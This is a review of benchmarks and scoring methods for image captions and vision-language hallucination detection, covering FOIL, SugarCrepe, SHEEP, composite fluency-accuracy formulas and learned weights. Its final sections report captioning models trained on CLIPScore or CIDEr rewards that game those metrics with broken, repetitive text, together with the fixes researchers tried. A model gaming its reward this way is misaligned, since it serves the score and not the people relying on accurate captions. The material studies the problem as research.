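The first term on the right is zero only if the two wordings are equally probable without the image, and correct grammar doesn't guarantee that. A program that never receives the photo can choose the more familiar caption, which is right if the photo shows a dog playing with the frisbee and wrong if it shows an otter. In a fair test, the false captions are on average as plausible as the true ones, so a text-only program does no better than chance.

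### One changed word

In FOIL, published in 2017, Shekhar and colleagues took correct captions and replaced a single word in each. For example, "A man riding a bicycle down a street" could become "A man riding a motorcycle down a street". A metric passes if it gives the true caption the higher score.

Recent metrics nearly always pass the FOIL test. Oi and colleagues report 97.8% for HarmonicEval, 97.0% for GPT-FLEUR and 96.8% for the original FLEUR. A version of FLEUR that also receives four human-written captions reaches 98.4%. These scores are so close to 100% that FOIL can now hardly separate the best metrics.

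These tests are also of little help in judging how a metric handles longer texts with naturally occurring errors. A metric that scored each true caption just 0.1 points above its altered version on a five-point scale would get 100% on FOIL, even if its scores couldn't show whether a particular caption was wrong. In ordinary use there is no corrected copy to compare with, and one wrong noun is a much smaller part of a 150-word description than of a ten-word caption.

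The same metrics do much worse on captions with errors that models really make. On MMHE captions, HarmonicEval's tau for correctness is 44.7 and FLEUR's is 33.9. Without ties, these scores would mean that HarmonicEval ordered about 72 of every 100 pairs as the experts did, and FLEUR about 67. The comparison with FOIL is partly unfair to the metrics, because some MMHE captions differ so little in accuracy that the experts' own order is uncertain.

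Because both captions in a FOIL pair are well written, a metric can also get a perfect score without responding to grammar at all.

### Clues in the false captions

If the false captions are clumsy, a model can do well without understanding the image. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found this problem in CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList, three earlier tests meant to measure whether a model understands how the parts of a scene fit together, such as who is doing what to whom. The false captions in these tests came from simple rules that replaced a word, swapped two words, shuffled the sentence or inserted "not". The results included "The grass is eating the horse", "Empty zebras" and "There is a words".

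Hsieh and colleagues ran two programs that receive no image. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. On nine of the ten tasks in the three tests, at least one of them beat all 17 versions of CLIP they tested.

They then built a replacement, SugarCrepe, in three stages. First, they told ChatGPT to write false captions that were fluent and sensible. For "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches", the old rules for swapping words had produced "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches". ChatGPT wrote "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches", which is also false but reads normally. Second, people checked the captions against the photos and removed any that were true. If the child on a sofa is a girl, for example, changing "child" to "girl" leaves the caption true.

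The third stage removed the clues that were left. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much higher the true caption scored than the false one, once with Vera and once with the grammar checker:

*g* = score(true caption) − score(false caption)

The two values of *g* place each pair on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each cell has a mirror image across zero, where the differences between the true and false captions' scores are the same size but reversed. The researchers kept equal numbers of pairs from each cell and its mirror image, discarding the surplus at random. In the 7,512 pairs that remained, a better score from either program no longer indicated which caption was true.

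The table shows some of the results. Each task is a choice between two captions, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Vera (text only) | Grammar checker (text only) | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| SugarCrepe, object replaced | 49.4% | 50.0% | 96.9% |
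| SugarCrepe, relation replaced | 49.4% | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| SugarCrepe, two objects swapped | 49.2% | 50.0% | 67.5% |

People scored between 97% and 100% on the SugarCrepe tasks, so the captions weren't ambiguous. CLIP could identify which objects were in a photo but was much worse at identifying how they were arranged.

The clumsy captions had also made some training methods look better than they were. One method trains CLIP to reject false captions like those in the tests. Hsieh and colleagues compared two versions of CLIP given extra training on the same collection of photos. The version trained only on true captions scored 61.2% at rejecting captions with an added "no" or "not", while the version also trained on such false captions scored 99.5%. On the nearest equivalent in SugarCrepe, where the false caption mentions an extra object or attribute, they scored 85.6% and 85.8%. The second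 version had probably learned to treat "not" as a sign of a false caption, which doesn't require understanding the photo.

The text-only scores of about 50% on SugarCrepe are less impressive than they look, because Hsieh and colleagues selected the pairs to produce those scores. They acknowledge that other clues may remain, and a different text-only program might find some that Vera and the grammar checker miss. Lin and colleagues got their best results on SugarCrepe by keeping part of the language prior, which suggests that the prior still helped identify the true caption.

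### Marking the wrong words

Testing whether a program can find an error in a long answer requires people to mark where the errors are (span-level annotation), rather than just having the program choose between two captions. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, used span-level annotation for SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian to questions about images. Many of the images are meant to mislead models, such as photos of three-legged cats, and some of the questions are about things that aren't there.

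Five vision-language models wrote 18,400 of the answers. Half of these were chosen at random, and a model judge selected the other half to include more of the rarer kinds of error. People wrote another 400 answers, and the researchers translated each into the other three languages and corrected the translations, making 1,600 including the originals. These people had to imitate the style of a language model and include one kind of mistake: inventing something, misdescribing something, misreading visible text or miscounting. The mistake had to be possible to spot from the image, and the rest of the answer had to be coherent and grammatical.

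Three annotators checked each answer. They were asked to mark the fewest characters that someone would have to change to make the answer correct. They also marked claims that the image couldn't confirm, such as "This is a beach in Thailand" for a beach that could be anywhere. They didn't score fluency, and could mention ungrammatical answers only in a comment box. They also didn't penalise omissions, so a vague answer could pass without any marked errors.

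Annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended. In one French example, a model had answered a question about a black sheep by saying that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators labelled this an invention, but one marked four short stretches of text, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the whole answer. A common measure of agreement is the overlap, or intersection over union:

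overlap = characters marked by both / characters marked by either

The first annotator marked 90 characters and the third marked all 168, so their overlap is 90/168, or 0.54, even though they agreed that the model had made up the grazing sheep.

### How much the text gives away

SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition, used SHEEP to test programs that look for errors. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 623 submissions from 27 teams. The teams had about 15,200 annotated answers for training, all written by models, and the human-written answers appeared only in the final test. Programs had to estimate the probability that each character of an answer belonged to an error. The organisers correlated these estimates with the share of annotators who had marked each character, and also measured the overlap between the two.

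Averaged over the four languages, the best systems reached a correlation of 0.58 and an overlap of 0.51. The correlation fell to 0.46 when they also had to name the type of error. These scores are modest, but disagreement among the annotators limited how high they could be. On the answers that the judge had selected, the average overlap between two annotators was only 0.42. That figure isn't directly comparable with the systems' 0.51, because the organisers compared each system with everything that any annotator had marked, and gave full credit for leaving an error-free answer unmarked.

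Three teams in the English contest described systems that read the text without the image. The table compares their correlations with those of the two leading teams, whose systems used the image.

| Team | Uses the image | Human-written answers | Random model answers | All English answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that marks nothing | No | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| HalluciNauts | No | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
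| USP | No | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| L1cache | No | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| vroom-vroom | Yes | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| TÜRKSAT | Yes | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The human-written answers give the clearest comparison, because nearly all of them contain an error and a team that marks nothing earns almost no credit. On these, the best text-only team scored 0.37, a little over half the top score of 0.68. The gap almost disappears on random model answers, but every team may have earned much of its score there from answers with no errors to find. The overall pattern was similar in the other languages. The best text-only team scored 0.39 in French, 0.42 in Italian and 0.42 in Chinese, against top scores of 0.59, 0.56 and 0.61.

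So even when the sentences are fluent, the wording shows a good deal about where the errors are. Part of the reason is probably the rule about claims that an image can't confirm. A program can flag a beach's country or a stranger's job as a likely guess without the photo. It could also learn from the training data which kinds of detail models often get wrong.

The gap reflects more than the benefit of having the image. The leading teams also used larger models and combined several of them, while the text-only teams mostly used XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller language model. Having the image didn't guarantee success either. SKstars, whose system included a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.36 in English, slightly below L1cache. The text-only figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the rankings use each team's best submission, which may not be the system the organisers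 described.

### Invented errors and real ones

FOIL, SugarCrepe and the human-written part of SHEEP all use deliberate errors, which may be easier to find than a model's own. Mickus and colleagues found some evidence of this. Two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error about 79% of the time for human-written answers, compared with 71% for random model answers. When the researchers had the model Gemma 3 name the type of error in each answer, or say that there was none, its choice matched at least one annotator's for 66% of the human-written answers and for 46% to 57% of the random answers, depending on which of the five models wrote them.

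The mix of errors also differs. The writers aimed for equal numbers of the four types and usually put one mistake in each answer. The model judge predicted far fewer misreadings and miscounts than inventions and misdescriptions in the models' answers. A balanced set is useful for testing whether a program can detect miscounting at all, but not for estimating how many errors it would catch in ordinary use.

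Still, invented errors are a reasonable guide to which detectors are better. Mickus and colleagues tested ten models as judges in all four languages and compared their scores on human-written answers with their scores on each model's answers. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, about as high as those between one model's answers and another's. In the competition, Vázquez and colleagues ranked the teams separately on human-written answers and on random model answers. The two rankings had correlations of 0.80 to 0.87 for locating errors, but the correlations were lower when programs also had to name the type of error, falling to 0.58 in Chinese. Someone who used human-written errors to choose a Chinese system for naming error types could easily pick one that does worse than its rivals on models' real errors.

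## How composite scores combine fluency with accuracy

Raters or a model judge can catch a visual error and still give the text a good overall score. Most overall scores are composites, which combine the scores on several criteria into one number, so good marks for wording can offset bad marks for accuracy to a degree that depends on the formula.

### Five rules applied to the same captions

Kasai and colleagues rated the first three captions below for precision (correctness) and recall (completeness). The fourth caption is invented, and is true but very disfluent. The five-point fluency scores are also invented, because their THumB protocol records fluency only as a penalty.

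| Caption | Precision (*P*) | Recall (*R*) | Fluency (*F*) | THumB penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A otter is laying on the sand next to two frisbees | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| A small animal laying on a rock with three frisbees | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Otter sand on laying, frisbees two the next | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Here are five ways to combine the scores:

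- Equal-weight mean: (*P* + *R* + *F*) / 3
- THumB: (*P* + *R*) / 2 − penalties
- Geometric mean: (*P* × *R* × *F*)^(1/3)
- Minimum fluency: (*P* + *R*) / 2 if *F* is at least 3, otherwise 0
- Tie-breaker: rank by (*P* + *R*) / 2, and use *F* only to separate ties

| Caption | Equal-weight mean | THumB | Geometric mean | Minimum fluency | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A otter… | 4.33 | 4.4 | 4.31 | 4.5 | 1st |
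| A dog… | 4.00 | 3.5 | 3.91 | 3.5 | joint 3rd |
| A small animal… | 4.00 | 3.5 | 3.91 | 3.5 | joint 3rd |
| Otter sand on… | 3.33 | 4.0 | 2.71 | 0 | 2nd |

Every rule ranks the first caption highest. THumB and the tie-breaker rank the broken caption above the one that calls the otter a dog, while the other three rules rank the broken caption last.

The "A otter" caption's lead over the dog caption also varies, from 0.9 under THumB to 0.33 under the equal-weight mean. Without fluency, the lead would be one point, half of the two-point difference in precision. The equal-weight mean averages three scores instead of two, which reduces the lead to a third of that difference, or 0.67. The caption loses a point of fluency for using "A" instead of "An", which reduces the lead by another 0.33. THumB subtracts only 0.1 for the same error.

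Under the equal-weight mean, one point of fluency offsets one point of precision. In THumB, losing a point of precision lowers the score by 0.5, as much as five easily corrected language errors. A single broken sentence lowers it by 0.5 or more. Kasai and colleagues also subtract 0.5 for a needlessly long caption, and 0.5 or 2 points for inappropriate comments on a person's looks.

The geometric mean depends on ratios, so a drop from 2 to 1 lowers the score more than a drop from 5 to 4. This is why the broken caption scores so low. The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the same five levels ran from 0 to 4, the broken caption would get 0 for fluency, and its composite score would also be 0 because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together.

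Which captions pass depends heavily on where the minimum fluency score is set. If the required fluency were 5 instead of 3, the "A otter" caption would fail because of one missing letter, while the dog caption would pass.

Fluency can also break ties within a single combined score, (*P* + *R*)/2 + 0.1*F*, where *P* is precision, *R* is recall and *F* is fluency. With whole-number scores, two different averages of precision and recall are at least 0.5 apart, while the fluency term can differ by at most 0.4, so fluency can never outweigh accuracy. But exact ties are rare when the scores are averages over many raters or over a judge's probabilities, so a strict tie-breaker would almost never apply.

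Kasai and colleagues suggest changing the weights to suit the use. On social media, for example, recall might matter more than precision. They also counted how often each source of captions did best on both precision and recall. This comparison doesn't require choosing weights, because a caption that is best on both has the highest combined score under any positive weights. Human captions were best on both for 327 of the 500 photos, VinVL-large captions for 180 and Up-Down captions for 74, with ties counted for every source involved.

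### What happens when nearly every text gets a 5

A criterion can have a large weight in the formula and still have little influence on the ranking. If the scores on different criteria are independent, the share of the variance in a weighted sum that comes from criterion *k* is

share = *w*_k² σ_k² / (sum of *w*² σ² over all criteria)

Here *w* is a criterion's weight in the formula and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. The criterion's effective weight is this share of the variance. Suppose, as before, that 95% of texts score 5 for fluency and the rest score 4 (standard deviation 0.22), while correctness scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5 (standard deviation 1.41). In an equal-weight sum of the two, fluency accounts for only about 2% of the variance, although its weight in the formula is 50%.

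Fluency rarely affects the order of two texts in this example. It breaks a tie in about 2% of pairs and creates one in about 1.5%, but it never reverses an order, because fluency scores differ by at most one point. Fluency's share of the variance would be higher if fluency and correctness were correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 and the shared variance split equally, it would be about 6%.

The real THumB penalties are also too small to change the order of the five sources of captions.

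The effect on the size of the scores is much larger. Imagine a well-written description of the wrong photo that scores 1 for correctness and completeness, and 5 for clarity, fluency and conciseness. Its mean is 3.4 out of 5, and its geometric mean is 2.6. If every text gets a 5 on those three wording criteria, and *a* is the average of correctness and completeness, the overall mean is

(2*a* + 15) / 5 = 3 + 0.4*a*

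The worst possible accuracy then gives 3.4 and the best gives 5. The ranking is the same as for accuracy alone, but every text would pass if the pass mark were 3. Differences between models are also only 40% as large as they are for accuracy alone.

Oi and colleagues use these five criteria in HarmonicEval. HarmonicEval gives GPT-4o only the text when scoring clarity, fluency and conciseness, so an error about the image can't lower those three scores unless it also makes the text read oddly.

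### Weighting by the judge's certainty

Despite its name, HarmonicEval doesn't take the harmonic mean of the scores. It takes a weighted average and sets the weights afresh for each text, giving more weight to the criteria on which the judge is more certain:

*w*_c ∝ σ_c^(−2(1 − γ)/γ)

In this formula, σ_c measures how widely the judge spreads its probability over the possible scores for one text, not how much scores vary across texts. If GPT-4o gives correctness a 90% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4, σ is 0.3. If it gives fluency a 99% chance of a 5 and a 1% chance of a 4, σ is about 0.1, so it is about three times as certain about fluency.

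The setting γ controls how much this certainty affects the weights. At γ = 1, the weights are equal. At γ = 0.5, each weight is proportional to 1/σ² (inverse-variance weighting). As γ approaches 0, only the score with the smallest σ counts. Oi and colleagues use 0.75 by default.

The next table applies the formula to two of the otter captions, using the precision, recall and fluency scores above. For both captions, the judge is assumed to be three times as certain about fluency as about precision or recall.

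| γ | Weight of fluency relative to precision | A otter… | A dog… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.1 | 4.25 | 4.26 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4.09 | 4.73 |

At the default setting, the dog caption scores slightly higher than the other caption. The two have the same recall, so the dog caption scores higher whenever fluency has more than twice the weight of precision. The score for the description of the wrong photo would also rise, from 3.4 to 4.0, if the judge's certainty were three times as high for all three wording criteria as for correctness and completeness.

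These results are calculated from the formula, not measured. Oi and colleagues don't report the weights that HarmonicEval produced, and the real weights may be less lopsided. A judge might split its probability between 4 and 5 for the fluency of "A otter", which would reduce the weight of fluency for that caption. It might also score the caption's accuracy with as much certainty as its grammar. The risk that fluency will outweigh accuracy is greatest when the judge gives a low accuracy score with little certainty, because the uncertainty reduces that score's weight.

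Inverse-variance weighting makes statistical sense when several instruments measure the same quantity. If one thermometer is more precise than another, the best estimate of the temperature gives it more weight. But fluency and correctness are different quantities, and certainty about the grammar doesn't show whether the text describes the photo correctly. Oi and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say full inverse-variance weighting is unreasonable when each criterion has its own natural spread, and chose 0.75 as a compromise between full and equal weighting.

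Weighting each criterion by the judge's certainty is expected to adapt the score to different tasks without manual tuning. If a criterion is irrelevant to a task, the judge should be less certain about it and its weight should fall. That may work for irrelevant criteria, but being easy to judge doesn't make a criterion important. The weights also differ between texts, so one caption can overtake another just because the judge becomes less certain about its worst score.

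### What the HarmonicEval ablation found

On MMHE, setting γ to 0.5 gave 73.2% agreement with the experts' choices, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 72.6% for equal weights and 73.4% for the default setting.

The default's gain of 0.8 points over equal weights amounts to at most about three comparisons in 400, and the published percentages suggest that it was exactly three. The percentages fit totals of 192 comparisons for captions, 108 for phrases that pick out an object and 68 for answers to questions about pictures. With those totals, the default got one more comparison right than equal weights on each of these tasks. The two did equally well on documents. Because the average counts all four tasks equally, the one extra correct comparison on picture questions accounts for about half of the gain.

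Oi and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. Even if the weighting changed only those three choices, all three would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. If it also changed other choices, some for better and some for worse, the evidence is weaker still. The researchers acknowledge that 0.75 may not be the best setting for every task and model.

At γ = 0.01, where almost all the weight goes to the criterion on which the judge is most certain, agreement dropped to 57.7%. For captions it was 53.1%, barely better than chance. So certainty by itself is a poor guide to which text people prefer. Because the study didn't include a run without fluency, its results can't show whether the fluency score helped or hurt.

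*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes a different way to set weights, which starts from how well each criterion's scores separate texts. If nearly every text gets a 5 for fluency, this method should give fluency little weight. HarmonicEval could give fluency a lot of weight for the same texts, because a judge is likely to be certain about an obvious 5.

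### Weights learned from people's judgements

Researchers can also choose the weights that best reproduce human judgements. Berger and colleagues did this for whole metrics, not for criteria such as fluency. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and used linear regression to find the combination that best predicted people's ratings of captions. On all five of their rated datasets, the resulting metric, EnsembEval, correlated better with human ratings than any single metric they tested, beating the next best by 0.2 to 2.1 points.

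The learned weights are hard to interpret. CIDEr got a weight of −0.15, although it correlated positively (52.1) with human ratings from the same collection. Berger and colleagues think the negative weights compensate for overlap between similar metrics. A learned weight therefore reflects what a score adds to the others in the formula, which may have little to do with how much people care about it, so fluency could get a negative weight even if no rater preferred bad grammar.

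Learning the weights of a composite score can't add information that its component scores lack. When Berger and colleagues combined the five most popular metrics, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE, the combination did worse than SPICE alone on three of the five datasets.

The weight of a criterion that barely varies is especially hard to learn. With standard deviations of 0.22 for fluency and 1.41 for correctness, and no correlation between them, the margin of error would be about 6.5 times as large for fluency's weight as for correctness's. Estimating both weights equally precisely would take about 42 times as many rated texts for fluency.

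*EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) learned weights for separate criteria, though for online shopping texts without images. Three model judges scored each text from 0 to 10 on whichever of 37 abilities applied to the task. People who worked in retail compared pairs of texts, and the researchers looked for non-negative weights that put the preferred text ahead by a set margin. Each task had its own weights, but the method pulled them towards those of similar tasks so that a few comparisons couldn't distort them.

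The weighted scores matched people's choices 88.96% of the time on new examples, compared with 78.54% for conventional scoring by a model judge. They also did better than an equal-weight average of the abilities. The main tests used only pairs on which all the annotators agreed, so the match rate would probably be lower on pairs that are harder to judge.

Style and language had the largest weight for user reviews and for reminders to buy something again. Liang and colleagues explain that the input largely determines the content of these texts, so they differ mainly in how naturally they read. Content had the largest weight for product descriptions and customer service. Captions by current models vary a great deal in content but hardly at all in fluency. A fluency weight learned from such captions would probably be small, but it wouldn't measure how people would react to a badly worded caption.

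Learned weights also vary with the judge and the data. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated how much different text attributes contributed to model judges' decisions. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Wordier answers tended to win in one preference dataset and lose in another. Weights that work for one judge or dataset may therefore work badly for another.

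Applying weights after the judge has scored each attribute may work better than telling the judge which attributes matter. *JudgeProfile* put six important attributes into the prompt for Qwen3.5-4B, which raised the model's accuracy from 63.8% to 66.8%. Weighting the model's separate scores on the same six attributes raised accuracy to 68.6%.

A language model can also choose the weights without any human ratings. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare the criteria two at a time and decide which matters more. The method then checks the answers for contradictions and revises them. This improved accuracy at predicting preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of criteria, from 10 for five criteria to 666 for 37.

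### Weights and the range of scores

How much more important correctness is than fluency depends on how much each can change. For example, price may matter more than colour to someone buying a car, but probably not if the cars differ in price by ten dollars. Decision analysts therefore ask people to value a "swing", the change from the worst available option to the best on each criterion.

Suppose people assign a value of 100 to raising a caption's correctness from 1 to 5. The captions they are comparing all score 4 or 5 for fluency, and they assign a value of 5 to that one-point improvement. Each point on the scale is then worth 25 for correctness and 5 for fluency. If the set also includes badly broken captions, and people assign a value of 60 to raising fluency from 1 to 5, each fluency point is worth 15 on average. The weight of fluency has tripled although people's preferences haven't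 changed, because repairing a broken sentence matters more to them than correcting a slip such as "A otter". No single weight per point fits both sets of captions. THumB allows for this by penalising broken sentences more heavily than slips.

Rescaling the scores before combining them can make matters worse. Suppose researchers rescale each criterion so that the lowest score in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If precision and recall run from 1 to 5 but fluency only from 4 to 5, the "A otter" caption gets 1, 0.75 and 0, for a mean of 0.58. The dog caption gets 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for a mean of 0.75. The dog caption now scores much higher because writing "A" instead of "An" lowers the mean as much as getting everything in the photo wrong.

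Dividing each score by its standard deviation has a similar effect. With standard deviations of 0.22 for fluency and 1.41 for correctness, a one-point drop in fluency is 4.5 standard deviations, while a drop from 5 to 1 in correctness is only 2.8.

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found evidence from text-only tasks that equalising criteria can backfire. They asked judges whether a response met each criterion and scored it by how much more probable "yes" was than "no". For each criterion, they then measured the gap between the average score of responses that met it and the average score of those that didn't. If a criterion has weight *w* and gap Δ, meeting it raises the total by *w*Δ on average, so equal weights give more influence to criteria with larger gaps.

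The researchers then used the correct answers to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap. With the judge Mistral-7B, the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Across three kinds of score and both datasets, rescaling lowered the share in five of six cases, partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion. A fluency score that barely distinguishes good wording from bad would have the same problem.

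Unequal gaps caused some mistakes. The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the gaps favoured the response that met more criteria, compared with 86.4% when the gaps favoured the other response. Fan and colleagues therefore left the gaps unequal but limited how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two responses. This ranked responses more accurately than the other methods they compared.

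## Whether fluency should count in the overall judgement

Researchers have to decide whether fluency should count towards the overall score before they decide how much it should count. Some leave it out of the total. Others deduct points only when the wording is faulty, give fluency a weight in every score, or report it separately and calculate no total.

### The case for each approach

The simplest argument for leaving fluency out is that nearly every text gets the same high mark, so the score adds little but rater noise to the total. Language errors are also the easiest to fix. A grammar checker can change "A otter" to "An otter" without the photo, but nobody can tell that an animal described as a dog is an otter without looking at it. Cheng and colleagues left fluency out of the CapArena guidelines, and *CCCaption* (2026) leaves it out of the training reward, which combines completeness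 and correctness.

Kasai and colleagues deduct little for a language error that a program could easily fix, and more when the meaning is unclear, as in "A cat is on a table with a cloth on it", where the cloth could be on the table or on the cat. Correct wording earns no points, so it can't make up for an error about the image.

Oi and colleagues give fluency a weight in every overall score. They call fluency "an essential criterion" because without it a correct but badly written text could get a high score. They designed HarmonicEval for many tasks and models, so they can't assume that every text will be well written.

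Matsuda and colleagues report three scores and no total, so that each criterion stays visible. Research on hallucination shows that a total can hide a loss on one criterion behind a gain on another. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in four ways to prefer accurate answers. On the AMBER benchmark, its hallucination score fell from 35.9 to between 25.1 and 26.9, but its coverage of the image also fell, from 51.7 to about 50. They didn't score fluency, but a total could hide a drop in fluency in the same way. The drawback of separate scores is that anyone choosing between two models still has to weigh the scores against each other, and may do so less consistently than with a published formula.

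### Do Kasai and Oi really disagree?

Kasai and colleagues wrote that fluency is "no longer crucial in ranking" strong captioning models, while Oi and colleagues called it "essential", but the two claims cover different cases. Kasai and colleagues were describing four models that wrote short English captions for everyday photos, and they added missing full stops and capital letters before rating the captions. Oi and colleagues were describing the requirements for a metric that can score any text. Both teams take points off for broken sentences.

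Adding points for fluency and deducting them for disfluency can produce the same ranking. On a five-point scale, adding 0.2 for each fluency point always gives a score exactly one point higher than subtracting 0.2 for each missing point, so the order stays the same. The size of the deduction or weight does affect the ranking, and added points can make a false caption look acceptable.

### Where wording still fails

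Badly broken text and repetition still occur, as in the MMHE caption with the stray computer term "UIView" in mid-sentence and the LongCap-Arena caption that kept repeating a sentence about a football stadium. Single examples don't show how often these faults occur.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, measured a related problem in six models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They used a language model to break detailed human descriptions of 198 images into small factual claims. They divided each generated caption into quarters and checked every sentence against those claims. A sentence counted as supported if it matched a claim, as hallucinated if it contradicted claims and matched none, and as generic if it did neither.

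| | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, six models | 52.7% | 33.3% |
| Generic, six models | 10.3% | 28.1% |
| Generic, human descriptions | 6.6% | 5.3% |

Hallucinations were most common in the middle of the captions, where models added finer details. In three of the six models, hallucinations were less common in the last quarter of the caption than in the first. Near the end, the models often wrote sentences such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant", which a program that checks only for hallucinations would not flag.

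Such a sentence is grammatical, so it would lose points only under a definition of fluency that penalises unnecessary phrases. The figures may also overstate the problem, because a true detail counts as generic if the human description left it out, and models probably mention minor details late. The human figures are a weak comparison, since Hu and colleagues checked each human description against claims taken from that same description.

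The rise in generic sentences ranged from 9 percentage points for InternVL3.5-8B to 38 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These models are about the same size, so a small model doesn't have to drift as badly as LLaVA-1.5-7B did.

Other languages are harder to assess because Kasai, Oi, Matsuda and their colleagues all collected fluency ratings for English text, and Berger and colleagues excluded papers on other languages from their survey. Models have less text to learn from in languages such as Khmer or Amharic, so they probably make more grammatical mistakes in them. Fluency scores near the maximum in English therefore don't justify dropping fluency from tests in those languages.

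### Training on a score that ignores grammar

Leaving fluency out is riskier when developers use the score for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes captions, a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring captions more likely. The model can then learn to write text that no ordinary captioning model would produce and that the score's designers never had to consider.

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, trained a captioning model to maximise CLIPScore. Its captions became more specific, but one description of parked planes ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP picked the right photo 42.5% of the time from the model's captions, compared with 29.5% from captions written by people. The model's CIDEr score was 11.2, down from 110.3 for a model with ordinary training. Some of that drop came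 from details that the human captions didn't mention, but much of it came from broken text.

*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) measured the damage more directly, by counting repeated words and the number of captions that ended with a word such as "of" or "a". It also introduced PAC-S++, a version of CLIPScore trained further on cleaner captions. The table compares the same captioning model after training with different rewards.

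| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption | Captions with a bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.755 | 112.4 | 1.5 | 0.3% |
| CIDEr | 0.751 | 129.6 | 1.3 | 24.7% |
| CLIPScore | 0.844 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 99.2% |
| PAC-S++ | 0.813 | 36.3 | 5.1 | 0.7% |
| PAC-S++ with human captions | 0.784 | 109.1 | 1.8 | 0.3% |

The model with the highest CLIPScore wrote by far the worst English. With a larger image encoder, only 34.8% of its captions had a bad ending, but the repetition was almost as severe. Training on CIDEr didn't prevent grammatical errors either, although CIDEr compares sequences of words. One caption from the model trained on CIDEr was "A street sign on the side of a." The phrase "on the side of a" is common in human captions, so the model probably gained points for it even though nothing followed.

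PAC-S++ is one repair. Cho and colleagues tried another, adding a separate grammar score to the reward:

reward = 2 × CLIPScore + *g*

Here *g* is the probability that the caption is grammatical, as estimated by a program trained on human captions and on copies with words repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled. With this reward, CIDEr rose from 11.2 to 71.0, but the share of photos that CLIP identified correctly fell from 42.5% to 35.8%. The captions still seem to have lost little real content. They included slightly more of the words that people had used for backgrounds and for relations between objects, and slightly fewer of the words for the objects themselves.

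In a comparison on 50 images, people preferred these captions 51% of the time and those from the model trained on CIDEr 31% of the time. Cho and colleagues didn't include the ungrammatical captions, so the result doesn't show how much people mind bad grammar when a caption is more informative.

Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, collected broken captions from models trained on CLIP-based rewards, trained a new version of CLIP to reject them, and used that version as the reward. In one set-up, this cut repeated words from 11.8 to 2.7 per caption; the figure before any reinforcement learning was 1.5.

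### The same problem in newer models

Those captioning models were small. Today's vision-language models start with a much stronger command of grammar and fail differently under reinforcement learning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of training the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. CapRL rewards captions that help a model answer questions about the image. RubiCap uses a rubric that includes fluency under "clarity". BalCapRL, their own method, has separate rewards for correctness, completeness and language quality.

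| Model | Correctness and completeness (DCScore) | Usefulness for answering questions (CaptionQA) | Pairwise preference (CapArena) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL's captions became far more useful for answering questions, but they also tripled in length and lost more comparisons in CapArena. Ye and colleagues describe this as a loss of fluency. The CapArena score is only indirect evidence of that, because CapArena isn't meant to reward style. The score could have fallen because the captions were longer and more cluttered, even if their grammar was no worse.

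BalCapRL did better than the untrained model on all three measures. A language model rates each caption's clarity, fluency and coherence, and the average becomes the language reward. This reward drops to zero if the caption is much longer or shorter than a reference caption. The method also changed the other rewards and how it combines them, so the improvement doesn't come from the language reward alone.

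Many developers also protect fluency indirectly. Hu and colleagues, for example, penalise the model during training for moving too far from its original word probabilities. Cho and colleagues trained their model without this penalty, which may help explain why its grammar collapsed. With the penalty, a developer can leave fluency out of the reward without ignoring it completely, because the original model already assigns higher probabilities to grammatical text.

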